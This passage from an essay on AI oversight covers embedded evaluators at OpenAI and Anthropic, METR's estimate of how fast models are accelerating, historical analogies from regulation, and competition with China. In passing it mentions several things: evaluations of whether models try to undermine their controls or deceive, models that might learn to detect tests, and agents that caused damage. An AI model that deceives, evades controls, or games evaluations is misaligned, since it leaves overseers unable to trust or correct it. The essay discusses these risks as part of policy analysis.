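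These terms matter because the redactions can be large. In November METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's concern that the evidence could help other developers go faster is sensible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

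Also in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give their plans, which can be set beside METR's earlier visits:

| Evaluator | Company | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
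| METR, with a Redwood Research employee | OpenAI | Three people, six days | The Hugging Face break-in |
| METR | Anthropic | Equal to about two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | How fast the models are improving |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |

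Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the programme falls short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shares the criticism but notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this.

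The 737 MAX shows why conversations with staff matter. An engineer questioned the plane's reliance on a single sensor, but only inside Boeing. Under rules like Apollo's, an engineer with similar doubts could reach an outsider only with the company's knowledge.

### How fast the product changes

Frontier AI models change much faster than aircraft or drugs. The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s airliner, and a pill contains the same compound years after its trials. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, they improved as much during METR's eleven weeks at the company as they previously would have in about 21 weeks. The estimate is based on scores on tests of ability, so it doesn't show that danger is growing at the same pace.

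Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. The FAA's rolling count of engine shutdowns worked on a similar principle, but it covered 12 months at a time, and an AI developer may release several models in a year. Confirmatory drug trials often take years, which would be far too slow for testing an AI model.

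### Boilers, meat and red flags

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, Washington University Law Review, 2026) draws lessons for AI mainly from American steamboats. An 1838 Act required inspectors to make sure boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress specified which materials boilermakers could use and required a hydrostatic test, in which inspectors fill a boiler with pressurized water to see whether it holds. Enforcement remained local and uneven. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

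Lindsey also examines the food laws of 1906. Large meatpackers came to support federal inspection once taxpayers were going to pay for it, while smaller competitors still faced compliance costs. From these cases and the British red flag law, Lindsey concludes that AI needs central enforcement and expert regulators who regularly update the rules. Lindsey criticises the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, because training costs fall quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, reportedly cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

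The main weakness of the steamboat comparison is that engineers knew how to test a boiler, so Congress could write the test into law, but nobody has an equivalent test for an AI model. A rule as specific as the 1852 Act might commit regulators to a test that models learn to detect. Lindsey also relies on the claim that the red flag law made Britain lose its lead in cars, but there is little evidence for it.

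### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for ordinary regulation to work. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades to arrive. They argue that better models don't affect the world until companies build products on them and people change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which gives regulators time to find and fix problems. They therefore favor measures that gather evidence and help society withstand accidents, such as incident reporting, over limits on who may build or publish powerful models.

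The Hugging Face break-in partly supports them, since ignoring warning signs is an ordinary management failure. But slow adoption doesn't protect the public from products that do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did. Adoption is also fast inside the AI companies. METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that is roughly right, the firms whose mistakes could matter most are also the ones that have adopted AI fastest.

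### Audits borrowed from other industries

Brundage and colleagues propose regular outside audits of AI companies, modelled partly on finance, aviation and food safety. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn of failures in the same industries, including Boeing's self-certification and the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop fraud by large clients.

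Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, that METR has too few staff, and that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, which would disqualify an accountant. Brundage and colleagues' paper has a related weakness, because its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could gain work from more auditing.

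Gyges is right that an evaluator without legal powers can't do a bank supervisor's job. But METR takes no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, whereas Boeing paid the engineers who acted for the FAA. METR's findings on Anthropic's acceleration have also had some effect, prompting calls for new regulation, according to NPR. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

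### The race with China

AI developers warn that safety rules will give China the lead, much as Henry Chaplin warned about French cars in 1896 and American chemical companies warn about foreign competitors now. These warnings are sometimes fair, as when airlines were already flying twin-engined airliners across the Atlantic under other countries' rules. But the older contests were mainly over sales, and a country that started late could catch up. Britain, for example, was making more cars than France by the mid-1930s.

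AI differs from these industries because a lead in AI has military value and might grow by itself if AI speeds up AI research. A country that fell behind might then find it much harder to catch up than British carmakers did.

How much a rule matters depends on how far ahead American companies are. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If a 30-day review stopped all work at an American company, it would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. The company would keep training its next model during the review, so the loss should be much smaller. Rules against stealing model weights would help protect the lead, but a six-month pause in development could use up all of it.

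Chinese developers also publish many of their weights, so American rules can't keep those models away from American users. The FAA can turn away a foreign airliner it considers unsafe, but nobody inspects files downloaded from abroad. Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer posed a similar problem because a release in any country affected everyone, and governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. That agreement could rely on figures for how much each country made and traded, but copies of model weights are much harder to count.
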